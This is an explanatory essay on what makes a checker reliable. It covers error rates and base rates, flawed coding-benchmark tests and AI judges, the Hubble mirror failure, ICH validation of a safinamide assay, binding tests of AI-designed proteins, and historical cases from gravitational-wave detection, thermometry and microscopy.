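# What makes an observer reliable enough to check another system

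## What a checker does and how it can be wrong

A checker is any method, person or program whose verdicts people use to judge another system's output or behaviour. Examples include a blood test, a panel of doctors reading the same scan, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and a red team, a group of people who deliberately try to make a system fail in order to find its flaws. A more recent example is the AI judge, an AI model (usually a language model) that grades or compares the outputs of other systems. Doctors, engineers and regulators act on such verdicts, often with no other information about what is being judged. How much they should trust a checker depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone has measured its error rate.

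SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies long used to compare their coding models. Each task comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code, and writes a change to the code, or patch. It never sees the tests, which run afterwards, and the patch counts as a solution only if it passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignored the type labels in the code. The programmer who originally fixed the problem wrote a new function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the tests import the function by it. A model can repair the tool correctly, give its function a different name, and fail with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

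A checker can also accept incorrect work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library whose curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. An AI system wrote an incorrect patch, which passed because the test used only data in which both coordinates were missing.

### Two errors and their names

The ground truth is the real state of the case, whether or not any checker can observe it. Here it is whether the patch fixes the problem. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the checker flags as faulty, and the diagram tool case shows how a false rejection can happen. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that the checker passes, as happened in the seaborn case.

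Nobody can observe the ground truth directly, so people score a checker against a reference, which is another checker whose verdicts they treat as the standard. OpenAI used a group of software engineers as its reference. At least six of them reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of those tasks. That figure doesn't apply to the full set of 500 tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the 138 because a model kept failing on them, so one would expect bad tests to be more common among them.

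Medicine has older names for the same quantities. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears. If "positive" means faulty, as it means diseased in a clinic, then sensitivity is 1 minus the false acceptance rate and specificity is 1 minus the false rejection rate. Papers on AI evaluation often treat correct answers as the positive cases instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this, so its sensitivity is 1 minus the false rejection rate. A reader comparing two papers first needs to check which class each one treats as positive.

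### What a verdict is worth depends on the base rate

Both rates are measured on items whose true state is known. One, for example, is how often the checker passes an item that is faulty. Someone using the checker's verdict needs the reverse, which is how likely an item is to be faulty given that the checker flagged it. Calculating this from the two rates also requires the base rate, the share of items that are faulty before any check.

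Take 2,000 outputs of which 100 are faulty, a base rate of 5%, and a checker with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%. It passes 10 of the 100 faulty outputs and flags the other 90. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. That makes 185 flagged outputs, of which 90 are faulty (49%). The remaining 1,815 pass, and 10 of those are faulty (0.6%). With *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate, the general formulas are:

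faulty share of flagged items = *b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)*r*]

faulty share of passed items = *ba* / [*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)]

The next table keeps the checker exactly as it is and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Faulty outputs in 2,000 | Flagged | Faulty share of flagged | Passed | Faulty share of passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 117 | 15% | 1,883 | 0.1% |
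| 5% | 100 | 185 | 49% | 1,815 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 400 | 440 | 82% | 1,560 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 1,050 | 9.5% |

A checker's flags are mostly false alarms when faults are rare, though its passes are reliable. If half the outputs are faulty, nearly all its flags are right, but almost one in ten of the outputs it passes is faulty.

This affects even very good checkers. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) includes an audit of an automatic checker on 1,200 outputs with known labels. The checker accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones, so it agreed with the labels 99.25% of the time. But two thirds of the outputs in that audit were invalid. If the same checker were used on work in which only 1% of outputs were invalid, then by the formula above only about 40% of its flags would be right.

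Published figures also mix the two kinds of share. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. This is the faulty share of passed items, the figure in the last column of the table, rather than the false acceptance rate. It would have been different for the same tests if the competing models had been weaker.

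### Repeatable and wrong

Random error varies from one run to the next and averages to zero over many runs, while bias shifts the scores in the same direction every time. Suppose an AI judge scores each essay 40 points too low on average, and its repeated scores for the same essay have a standard deviation of 30 points. If the errors on separate runs are independent, the mean of *n* runs has a standard deviation of 30/√*n*, so averaging nine runs reduces it to 10 points. The mean will still be about 40 points too low, however many runs are averaged.

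The same goes for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose one checker has a 30% chance of error on every item, independently on each run, and another is always wrong on a fixed 30% of items and always right on the rest. After a single run, they look identical. If we run each checker nine times and take the majority verdict, the first checker's error rate falls to about 10%, while the second's stays at 30%.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two runs were enough to get consistent scores from a judge. Averaging did not make the scores accurate, and on three of the four sets of English essays the judges still did worse than a second trained human rater. Pairs of judges whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation does not reflect this gap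 because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

Repeatability is how closely a checker's verdicts agree when it judges the same item again. The international vocabulary of metrology, as quoted by Techniques de l'Ingénieur, specifies repeats with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location over a short time. If one of these causes the same error every time, the repeats won't reveal it. Validity is whether the verdict tracks the property people want to measure rather than something that merely goes with it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns this into a two-part test for AI judges. The verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the property, and it should change when a small edit does. A judge that gave every text the same mark would be perfectly repeatable and pass the first part, but it would fail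 the second.

A checker can give the same result every time and still be wrong, as happened with the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope. Opticians at the Perkin-Elmer Corporation repeatedly measured the mirror and polished the places where it departed from the right shape. They checked it with a reflective null corrector, a device of two small mirrors and a lens that projects an optical template of the correct surface. By the end, the mirror fitted the template to better than 0.014 of a wavelength of light, inside the contract's tolerance. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) explains why the telescope still could not focus after its launch in April 1990. The lens in the device was 1.3 millimetres out of place, where the design allowed 10 micrometres, so the template was wrong and the mirror was off by 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the specified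 tolerance. The investigators found the device still set up as the opticians had left it. They used it to take a new interferogram, a photograph of light fringes that reveals errors of shape, and found it virtually identical to one from June 1982, which showed that the device was still producing the same error eight years later.

### What an imperfect checker is good for

A checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. The one in the worked example misses a tenth of the faults, and about half its flags are false alarms, but it still cuts the share of faulty outputs among those that get through from 5% to 0.6%. A human reviewer who reads only the flagged outputs reads 185 instead of 2,000 and sees 90 of the 100 faults. Whether the ten missed faults are tolerable depends on what they are, since ten wrong drug doses are much more serious than ten clumsy sentences.

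Perkin-Elmer tested Hubble's main mirror with two instruments that it considered less accurate than its primary one. Both clearly showed the mirror's fault, but the company's staff attributed the discrepancy to the two instruments. NASA's board later calculated that one was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the other to 0.14. Neither was accurate enough to certify the mirror, but both could detect its error of 0.4 of a wavelength, and their results could have kept it from being launched.

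A checker also doesn't have to be better than the system at the system's own task. Multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation is far easier than finding the factors, and a test script for a diagram tool can check a patch but could not write one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gave an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and had it choose one. Its choices solved 78.2% of the tasks, a modest gain over the 76.8% solved by the best of the three models alone. Perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. The hidden tests that decided what counted as solved are the same ones that OpenAI found inadequate.

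People can plan around an error rate they know. With a false rejection rate of 5%, a team can expect about 95 false alarms in 1,900 sound outputs and hire reviewers accordingly. Lee and colleagues show that known rates even allow an exact correction of the overall score. When people don't know about a checker's errors, they blame the results on something else. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a set of automatic checks for software that AI agents had rebuilt, most of which caused the checks to reject sound work. In all but one case, the researchers had first attributed the discrepancy to the model.

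Unknown errors also distort comparisons, because they affect some systems more than others. With Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, the leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. The stronger tests also had errors. Before the main evaluation, the team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required some quirk of the original programmer's solution, and had to revise or remove them. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. OpenAI uses such benchmark results when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

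### Three conditions for trust

A checker can serve as a trusted reference if someone has validated it for a stated use and measured its errors, and if the errors are independent of those of the system it checks.

A claim that a checker is reliable has to specify the use, because a checker's error rate depends on the kind of item it checks. DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, has hand-written checks for each task. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark, in which those checks accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time, against 8.5% for SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve had an interest in the result and used an AI judge as its reference. Even if the 0.3% figure is right, it applies to patches that AI models happened to write. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harder test, which deleted one piece of the correct solution for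 each task and submitted the rest. The incomplete fix got full marks in 36 of 106 tasks. The two results are compatible, but the second is the better guide for someone who wants to catch half-finished work.

Measuring a checker's errors requires a calibration set, which is a set of items with trusted labels to score its verdicts against. Perkin-Elmer's engineers called their null corrector "certified", but NASA's board found no record of any certification, and nobody had remeasured the lens spacing after assembly.

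Independence is the easiest of the three to overlook. A false acceptance rate of 10% is an average over some collection of faults, so the actual rate can be much higher if the system tends to produce the faults that the checker misses. A case on which both are wrong in the same way is a shared error. The flaw in the Hubble mirror was a shared error, and the manufacturing process guaranteed it, because the opticians polished away every flaw the device could detect and left the one it couldn't. Any developer who improves a system until it passes a checker runs the same risk.

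All three conditions depend on trusted labels, but those labels came from another checker, which makes errors of its own. Who checks that checker, and where can the chain of checks reasonably stop?

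## How a laboratory assay is validated

Drug manufacturers depend on assays, laboratory procedures that measure how much of a substance a sample contains, to check every product they sell. Regulators want evidence that an assay works before they accept its results. The standard guide to that evidence is *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules. The guideline, Q2(R2), took effect in the European Union on 14 June 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*.

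Kamel and El-Abassy (2025), in *Stability-indicating spectrophotometric quantification of safinamide*, followed an earlier version of these steps for safinamide, a drug for Parkinson's disease. In their assay, the analyst dissolves ground tablets in ethanol, shines ultraviolet light through the solution and records its absorption at each wavelength. Safinamide breaks down in acid into a compound that absorbs at similar wavelengths, so software narrows the overlapping bands. The analyst then reads the signal at 235 nanometres, where the breakdown product contributes nothing, and converts it to a concentration using a line fitted to readings from solutions of known concentration.

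### The intended use

Before any experiment, the laboratory writes a protocol that states what the assay is for, which properties it will test and what results would count as a pass. Analysts who chose the criteria afterwards could pick ones that their results met.

Which properties a laboratory must validate depends on what the assay is for. If the assay only confirms that a tablet contains safinamide, ICH normally expects only a test of selectivity, the ability to respond to the target substance and not to others. (Chemists also call this specificity, which is unrelated to the statistical term.) An assay that checks whether an impurity stays under a limit also needs a detection limit. Measuring how much safinamide a tablet contains requires accuracy, precision and a calibrated range. The laboratory chooses the numerical criteria, and those in the table are illustrative ones for an assay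 of safinamide tablets.

| Property | Experiment | Error it would expose | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Measure blank tablets, and mixtures of drug and breakdown product | Other substances counted as drug | Blank below the detection limit; 98–102% of the drug found in each mixture |
| Accuracy | Measure three known concentrations, three times each | Bias | Mean and its 95% confidence interval within 98–102% of the true value |
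| Repeatability | Compare the repeats from a single day | Random error within a run | Relative standard deviation at most 1% |
| Intermediate precision | Change the day, analyst and instrument | Errors that are constant within a run but differ between runs | Relative standard deviation at most 2% |
| Reproducibility | Send the same material to several laboratories | Errors peculiar to one laboratory | Relative standard deviation at most 3% |
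| Response and range | Measure at least five concentrations | A calibration line that doesn't fit | No pattern in the deviations between 80% and 120% of the labelled content |
| Detection and quantitation limits | Measure samples close to each limit | Amounts lost in the noise | Quantitation limit below the lowest amount to be reported |
| Robustness | Change wavelength, temperature or timing slightly | Dependence on settings that drift | Result changes by at most 1% |

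### Selectivity

Kamel and El-Abassy made the breakdown product by heating safinamide in acid for six hours, then mixed it with intact drug in five proportions. The assay found between 99.6% and 101.2% of the drug, even in a mixture with twice as much breakdown product as drug. They also added known amounts of safinamide to a tablet solution they had already measured, and recovered an average of 100.1% of the added drug.

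That second experiment would reveal a tablet ingredient that weakens or amplifies the drug's signal, but not one that adds a constant amount to it, because that amount is present both before and after the addition and cancels out. Detecting that kind of ingredient requires testing a blank tablet, made with every ingredient except the drug.

Acid is also only one way to damage a drug. ICH recommends testing an assay meant to detect deterioration on samples exposed to various physical and chemical stresses, or on products that have aged in storage. Light or oxygen might produce a compound that does absorb at 235 nanometres, and good results with the acid product are little evidence that the assay would work when that compound is present. If a laboratory can't obtain the likely interfering substances, it can compare its results with those of a second procedure, ideally one that uses a different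 measurement principle.

### Accuracy and precision

Kamel and El-Abassy tested accuracy by measuring solutions of 10, 15 and 25 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL) three times each. The mean recovery, the amount found as a percentage of the known amount, was 100.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.66 percentage points. The nine results give a 95% confidence interval of about 100.0% to 101.0%, well within the illustrative criterion.

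But recovery can't expose an error in the standard. The manufacturer supplied the safinamide with a certified purity of 99.8%, and the analysts used it for both the calibration line and the test solutions. If the powder had been only 95% pure, both sets of solutions would have been too weak by the same proportion. Recovery would still have been 100%, but the assay would have overstated the content of every tablet by about 5%. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had the same problem with the Hubble mirror, which matched a faulty template. Comparing the powder with a reference material from a separate source would reveal the error.

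A comparison with another assay can also help, but only if it can detect a difference. Kamel and El-Abassy measured tablets five times with their own assay and compared the results with five from a published one. The means were 100.1% and 101.3% of the labelled content, and a *t*-test found no significant difference. But with so few results and so much scatter, the means would have had to differ by about 1.9 percentage points to reach significance. The published method was also spectroscopic, so the two may have shared some sources of error.

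In the precision tests, the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.22% within a day and 0.69% across three days. Most of the variation therefore came from something that stayed constant during a day but changed between days, perhaps the freshly made solutions or the room temperature. Averaging more readings from the same day wouldn't remove this variation, just as repeated runs didn't remove the bias of the AI judges that scored essays.

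For this reason ICH wants laboratories to test the assay on different days and with the range of analysts, equipment and conditions expected in practice. It doesn't usually require a trial between laboratories for a company's own application. Such trials matter more when many sites will use the procedure, for example when an official pharmacopoeia (a published collection of drug standards) will include it.

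### Response, range and the smallest measurable amount

The calibration line for safinamide covers 5 to 30 µg/mL. If an analyst dilutes the tablet solution so that a tablet with the labelled content gives 20 µg/mL, tablets with 80% to 120% of that content give 16 to 24 µg/mL, well within the calibrated range.

The line's equation is signal = 1.187 + 0.092 × concentration. Because the line doesn't pass through zero, doubling the concentration doesn't double the signal. Suppose someone calibrated with only a 20 µg/mL solution, which gives a signal of 3.03, and assumed that the signal was proportional to concentration. They would read a 10 µg/mL solution, which gives a signal of 2.11, as 13.9 µg/mL, an error of 39%. Measuring at least five concentrations, as ICH recommends, prevents that mistake and also shows whether the points follow a line. Some biological assays have an S-shaped response,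 so the laboratory fits a curve instead.

At low concentrations the signal gets lost in random variation. The detection limit is the smallest amount that an assay can reliably tell apart from none, and the quantitation limit is the smallest amount that it can measure with acceptable accuracy and precision. One way to estimate them uses σ, the standard deviation of the signal when little or no drug is present, and *S*, the slope of the calibration line:

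detection limit = 3.3σ/*S*

quantitation limit = 10σ/*S*

Kamel and El-Abassy took σ from the uncertainty in the intercept of their line. Their published limits imply that σ was about 0.0317. With a slope of 0.092, the detection limit is 3.3 × 0.0317/0.092 = 1.14 µg/mL and the quantitation limit is 10 × 0.0317/0.092 = 3.45 µg/mL.

The factor of 3.3 balances false alarms against misses. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution, and the analyst reports "detected" whenever the signal is more than 1.645σ above that of a blank. A blank will cross this threshold 5% of the time. A sample whose true signal is another 1.645σ higher, or about 3.3σ above the blank, will fall below the threshold 5% of the time. A sample at half the detection limit will be missed about half the time. At the quantitation limit, the signal is ten times σ, so a single measurement has a standard deviation of roughly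 10% of its value.

Both limits for safinamide lie below 5 µg/mL, the lowest concentration on the calibration line, so they depend on the line holding below the measured range. ICH says that a laboratory should normally confirm an estimated quantitation limit by testing samples at or near it.

None of this matters much for measuring the drug in a tablet, but it does for the breakdown product, whose detection limit was 0.44 µg/mL. Even in the strongest solution within the assay's range, which contains 30 µg/mL of drug, that limit is 1.5% of the drug concentration. A tablet could therefore contain the breakdown product at 1% and still give a result of "none detected", and limits on impurities in medicines are often lower than 1%. An assay can measure a drug well in the presence of its breakdown product without being sensitive enough to rule out the breakdown product in a tablet.

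### Robustness

In a robustness test, analysts change the assay's settings slightly to find out whether normal drift in a laboratory would spoil the results. For safinamide, wavelength is an obvious setting to try. The breakdown product's signal passes through zero at 235 nanometres, so an instrument that actually measures at 236 might count some of the product as drug. Another is the bandwidth setting in the software. Kamel and El-Abassy tried several values until they got well-separated spectra and consistent recoveries. A robust assay should give nearly the same result at a slightly different bandwidth.

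If analysts tune an assay's settings to give good recoveries on certain samples, testing accuracy on those same samples will make the assay look better than it is. To prevent this in procedures that combine many input variables, such as a whole spectrum, ICH requires the final validation to use samples that were not used in the calibration.

### The chain of calibrations

A laboratory that weighs out a standard relies on its balance. Someone calibrated that balance with reference weights, a calibration laboratory compared those weights with more accurate ones, and so on up to a primary standard, which laboratories accept without comparing it to a higher one. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a primary standard and every link has a stated uncertainty. The purity of the safinamide powder needs its own chain, because even a perfect balance weighs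 any impurities along with the safinamide.

Uncertainty grows at each link. When the errors are independent, their squares add:

combined uncertainty = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + *u*₃² + …)

Suppose the purity of a primary standard has an uncertainty of 0.1%, expressed as a standard deviation. Comparing the laboratory's own working standard with it adds 0.3%, which brings the total to √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32%. Preparing the solutions adds 0.4%, for a total of 0.51%. The measured day-to-day variation of 0.69% brings the total to 0.86%. Laboratories usually report double this figure, which covers about 95% of cases if the errors are normally distributed. A tablet measured at 100.9 milligrams would then contain 100.9 ± 1.7 milligrams.

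The total depends mostly on its largest component, the day-to-day variation. Halving that variation would lower the total from 0.86% to 0.62%, while a perfect primary standard would lower it only to 0.85%. Independence also matters, because if the last three errors always had the same sign, they would add up to 1.39%.

### Keeping the assay trustworthy

Validation shows how an assay performed at the time of the study, but its performance can change as lamps age and reagents spoil. Laboratories therefore include a blank, which should give no signal, and a control sample of known content, which should give the correct value, in every run. The control sample should come from a different source than the calibration standard, or an error in the standard will affect both and go unnoticed.

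Analysts plot the control sample's results on a control chart, a graph with lines at the long-term mean and at two and three standard deviations on either side. If the control averages 100% with a standard deviation of 0.7%, the outer lines are at 97.9% and 102.1%. A stable assay crosses them in only about 3 runs per 1,000, so a crossing is good reason to stop and investigate.

Small shifts are harder to catch. If the assay starts reading 0.7% too high, each run has a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper line, so the first crossing takes 44 runs on average. Many laboratories therefore also watch for patterns, such as eight consecutive results on the same side of the mean. In a stable assay, eight consecutive results have a 0.8% chance of showing that pattern. After the shift, they have a 25% chance of all lying above the old mean.

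A control chart compares a laboratory with its own past, so it won't reveal an error that has been there from the start. Proficiency testing can. An organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories without telling them its content, and scores each result as

*z* = (reported value − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test

In proficiency testing, a laboratory's score is the difference between its result and the assigned value, divided by a standard deviation. A laboratory that reports 103 milligrams when the assigned value is 100 and the standard deviation is 1.2 scores 2.5. Organisers commonly accept scores between −2 and 2 and treat anything beyond 3 in either direction as a failure, so this laboratory should look for a cause. Accreditation bodies generally expect laboratories to take part in these tests. Analysts who recognise a test sample may treat it with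 unusual care, so some organisers disguise it as an ordinary one. The test also can't reveal a bias common to all participants when the assigned value is just the average of their results.

A laboratory should revalidate an assay when something changes. For example, a new tablet ingredient could interfere with the signal, so the laboratory would repeat the selectivity test but might not need to repeat every other test. When an assay moves to another laboratory, ICH asks for partial or full revalidation, a comparison on representative samples, or both, unless the company can justify omitting them.

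### Where validated assays still fail

A common cause of failure is a type of sample that the validation didn't include. *Recent HPLC-UV Approaches for Cannabinoid Analysis* (Silva, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reviews assays of cannabis compounds in materials as different as flowers, oils, food and blood plasma. In most European countries, a plant with no more than 0.2% THC, the main psychoactive compound, counts as hemp. But much of a plant's THC is present as an acid that heat converts into THC. A hot extraction can therefore raise the THC content before the measurement, so that even an accurate measurement of the extract overstates the THC in the plant. Spiking doesn't fully solve such problems, because pure THC added to ground leaves may dissolve more easily than the THC inside them.

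Contamination can also cause a false positive, because quantitative PCR copies a stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure, even if the sample held only a trace of stray DNA. ICH's example for this technique includes a control with no DNA template. This control detects a contaminated reagent, which affects every tube, but not a splash that lands in one patient's sample.

Sometimes an assay correctly measures one quantity when people need to know another. Kamel and El-Abassy ground ten tablets together, as is normal for a content assay. If five of them had contained 50 milligrams and five 150, the result would still have been a perfect average of 100 milligrams. The content of a ground tablet also doesn't show whether a whole one dissolves properly. Manufacturers test uniformity and dissolution separately, and each test needs its own validation.

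### Testing proteins that an AI model designed

A recent use of assays to check an AI system raises all of these issues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports evidence that proteins designed with the company's models bound to five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, describes the procedure. GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins that should attach to a chosen human protein. A specialised model supplied the amino-acid sequences, and two others filtered the candidates. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed binding. This rate is for the whole pipeline, including the filters, not for GPT-6.2 by itself.

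A binding test has an advantage over an AI judge. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that the physical world doesn't try to deceive an experimenter. A model's explanation of its design, however convincing, has no effect on whether the protein attaches. The assay can still be wrong, and the conclusions it supports depend on the controls.

A hit means little without a negative control, because some proteins stick to almost anything, including the surface that holds the target. The laboratory should therefore also test each design against a bare surface or an unrelated protein. If 1% of non-binding designs gave a positive signal, 322 of them would produce about three false hits. Faisal reports 18 hits for one target, IL-17A, but only one for another, TrkA. A 1% false-positive rate would hardly affect the conclusion about IL-17A, but it could account for the single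 TrkA hit.

The other 287 designs gave no evidence of binding, which is weaker than evidence that they don't bind. A positive control, a protein already known to attach to the target, shows whether the target was intact and the instrument working. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a similar test of proteins designed by Anthropic's Claude. One of the 16 targets clumped together and gave no usable measurement, so the designs for that target can't be counted as failures. The laboratory also needs to confirm that it produced each design intact, since a protein that never folded can't bind.

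If all those controls are in order, the detection limit determines how much a negative result means. Chemists describe binding strength by the dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration at which half the target molecules are occupied. At a concentration *C* of the designed protein, the occupied share is *C*/(*C* + *K*), if there is much less target than designed protein. Suppose a laboratory tests each design at a concentration of 1 micromolar and can detect a signal once 10% of the target is occupied. It will then detect designs with a *K* of up to 9 micromolar. If there is no signal, *K* is probably higher, so the design binds weakly or not at all. At 0.1 micromolar, the same instrument would only detect designs with a *K* of up to 0.9 micromolar, so it would miss a design with a *K* of 2 micromolar that the first test would detect.

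Hit rates from different laboratories are hard to compare. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares OpenAI's 10.9% hit rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Different targets, concentrations or thresholds for a hit could explain some of that gap. Faisal notes that OpenAI's preprint gives no affinity constants, which would have allowed a more direct comparison of how tightly the designs bind.

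A protein that binds its target tightly may still be useless as a medicine. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety as properties to test later. A protein could bind firmly to IL-17A at a spot where it blocks nothing, and it would still correctly count as a hit in the binding assay.

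## What a reference rests on when nothing better exists

People validate a checker against a reference, but the reference needs validating too, and so does whatever they validate it against. The sequence either goes on forever, returns to a checker already in use, or stops at something people accept without a further check, as a chain of calibrations stops at a primary standard. Since nobody can go on forever, people need a reason other than a further check to trust the place where they stop.

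### The experimenters' regress

The problem is worst when scientists look for something that nobody has detected before. Kamel and El-Abassy could test their safinamide assay on solutions they had weighed out themselves, but Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had no way to make a gravitational wave of known strength. These waves are tiny distortions of space that general relativity predicts. Weber hung up aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne and attached crystals that turn faint vibrations into electrical signals. In 1969 he reported that detectors in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres apart, had responded at the same moment more often than chance would explain. Six other experiments detected no gravitational waves.

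The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and, in *Changing Order* (1985), drew a general argument from the case. If a detector finds nothing, either no detectable waves arrived or the detector is bad. To learn whether it is good, physicists have to see whether it gives the right result. But they built the detectors because they didn't know whether the right result was "waves" or "no waves". Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress and thought calibration couldn't break it. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic 2017) summarises his view that scientists escape the regress only through an agreement that comes from outside the experimental procedures. They might agree, for example, on whose laboratory is competent.

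### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, disputes this in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999). He has listed strategies experimenters can use to show that an instrument works before they know the answer it was built to find.

A reference can rest on calibration with a substitute signal. Weber's critics jolted their cylinders with electrical pulses of known energy and checked whether their equipment detected them. Their analysis caught the pulses more reliably than Weber's. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his analysis might suit better. So critics also ran his analysis on their own data, and still found no waves.

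Experimenters can also check that an instrument reproduces known effects. Earlier accelerators had measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson, so physicists at the Large Hadron Collider could confirm that their detectors gave the same mass before searching for the Higgs boson, whose mass nobody knew.

A search for other explanations of his result hurt Weber most. He had reported an excess of simultaneous signals between his detector and another group's. The two laboratories turned out to have labelled their recordings in different time zones, so the signals he had matched were about four hours apart. He had accidentally run a negative control, and his analysis had found coincidences in it.

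Collins reasonably questions the calibration. An electrical pulse pushes on one end of the cylinder, whereas a gravitational wave would stretch all of it, so the pulses are a useful test only if the detector responds to both in the same way. Weber accepted the test, and Collins thinks he could have defended his results longer by refusing it. The same doubt applies to any calibration set. For instance, bugs that a programmer plants in software are good stand-ins for natural bugs only if the checker catches both kinds equally easily.

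The time-zone mistake is different because it discredits Weber's analysis whatever one believes about gravitational waves. Weber could have answered every objection with a new assumption, but each assumption would have needed its own support. Collins shows that no single test can force a determined believer to give up. This doesn't show that physicists lacked good reasons to reject the result, and Franklin seems right that they had several.

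### How thermometers became reliable

Early thermometer makers faced a simpler version of this circular problem. Evenly spaced marks on a mercury thermometer are right only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To test that, the makers had to know the temperature at each step, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how people developed thermometers without already having a reliable one to check them against. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, which is crude but usually right about large differences. They then made thermoscopes, tubes without a scale in which liquid or air expanded when things felt hotter. Once these agreed with sensation in the clear cases, people used them to correct sensation in the unclear ones. If you take one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold, and put both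 in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading on both sides of the basin.

Thermoscopes also helped people find events that always seemed to happen at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice and the boiling of water. Makers marked those two points and divided the distance between them into degrees. With the new thermometers, investigators found that the temperature of boiling water depends on the air pressure and even on the vessel, so they moved the upper mark to the temperature of the steam above the water, at a standard pressure. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, because at each stage people used an imperfect standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first.

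Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air can agree at the two fixed points, 0 and 100 degrees, and still disagree at 50. In the eighteenth century Jean-André Deluc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the temperature each mixture should have, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to it. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which he couldn't confirm without a trusted thermometer.

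The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test in the 1840s that assumed much less. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if thermometers of a certain type are correct, they must agree. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Regnault's mercury thermometers, made from different kinds of glass, differed by several degrees at high temperatures because the glass expands too. Air thermometers that he filled at different pressures agreed much more closely, so he preferred air.

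Comparability can rule out a type of instrument but can't prove that one is right, since all air thermometers might be wrong by the same amount. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without relying on any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule then put the error of the air thermometer between 0 and 100 degrees at less than a tenth of a degree. They used ordinary thermometers in those experiments, so they were again using old instruments to correct old instruments.

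### Agreement between different instruments

Agreement is stronger evidence when the instruments have little in common. The philosopher Ian Hacking gives an example in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes show small dark spots in blood platelets, which might be real or produced by the microscope. Biologists placed platelets on a tiny metal grid with labelled squares, photographed them with an electron microscope, and then examined the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light that the specimen gives off. The spots were in the same places. Hacking argues that it would be an absurd coincidence if two such different physical processes produced the same false pattern. The grid also helps to check the microscopes because people drew it large and shrank it photographically, so they know what a correct image of it looks like.

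Two microscopes can agree and still be wrong if both are used on the same prepared cells, because the preparation can alter the cells. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes saw folds in the membranes of bacteria and named the folds mesosomes. Biologists later concluded that the chemicals used to preserve the cells had created the folds. A different microscope could easily have shown the same folds in the same preserved bacteria.

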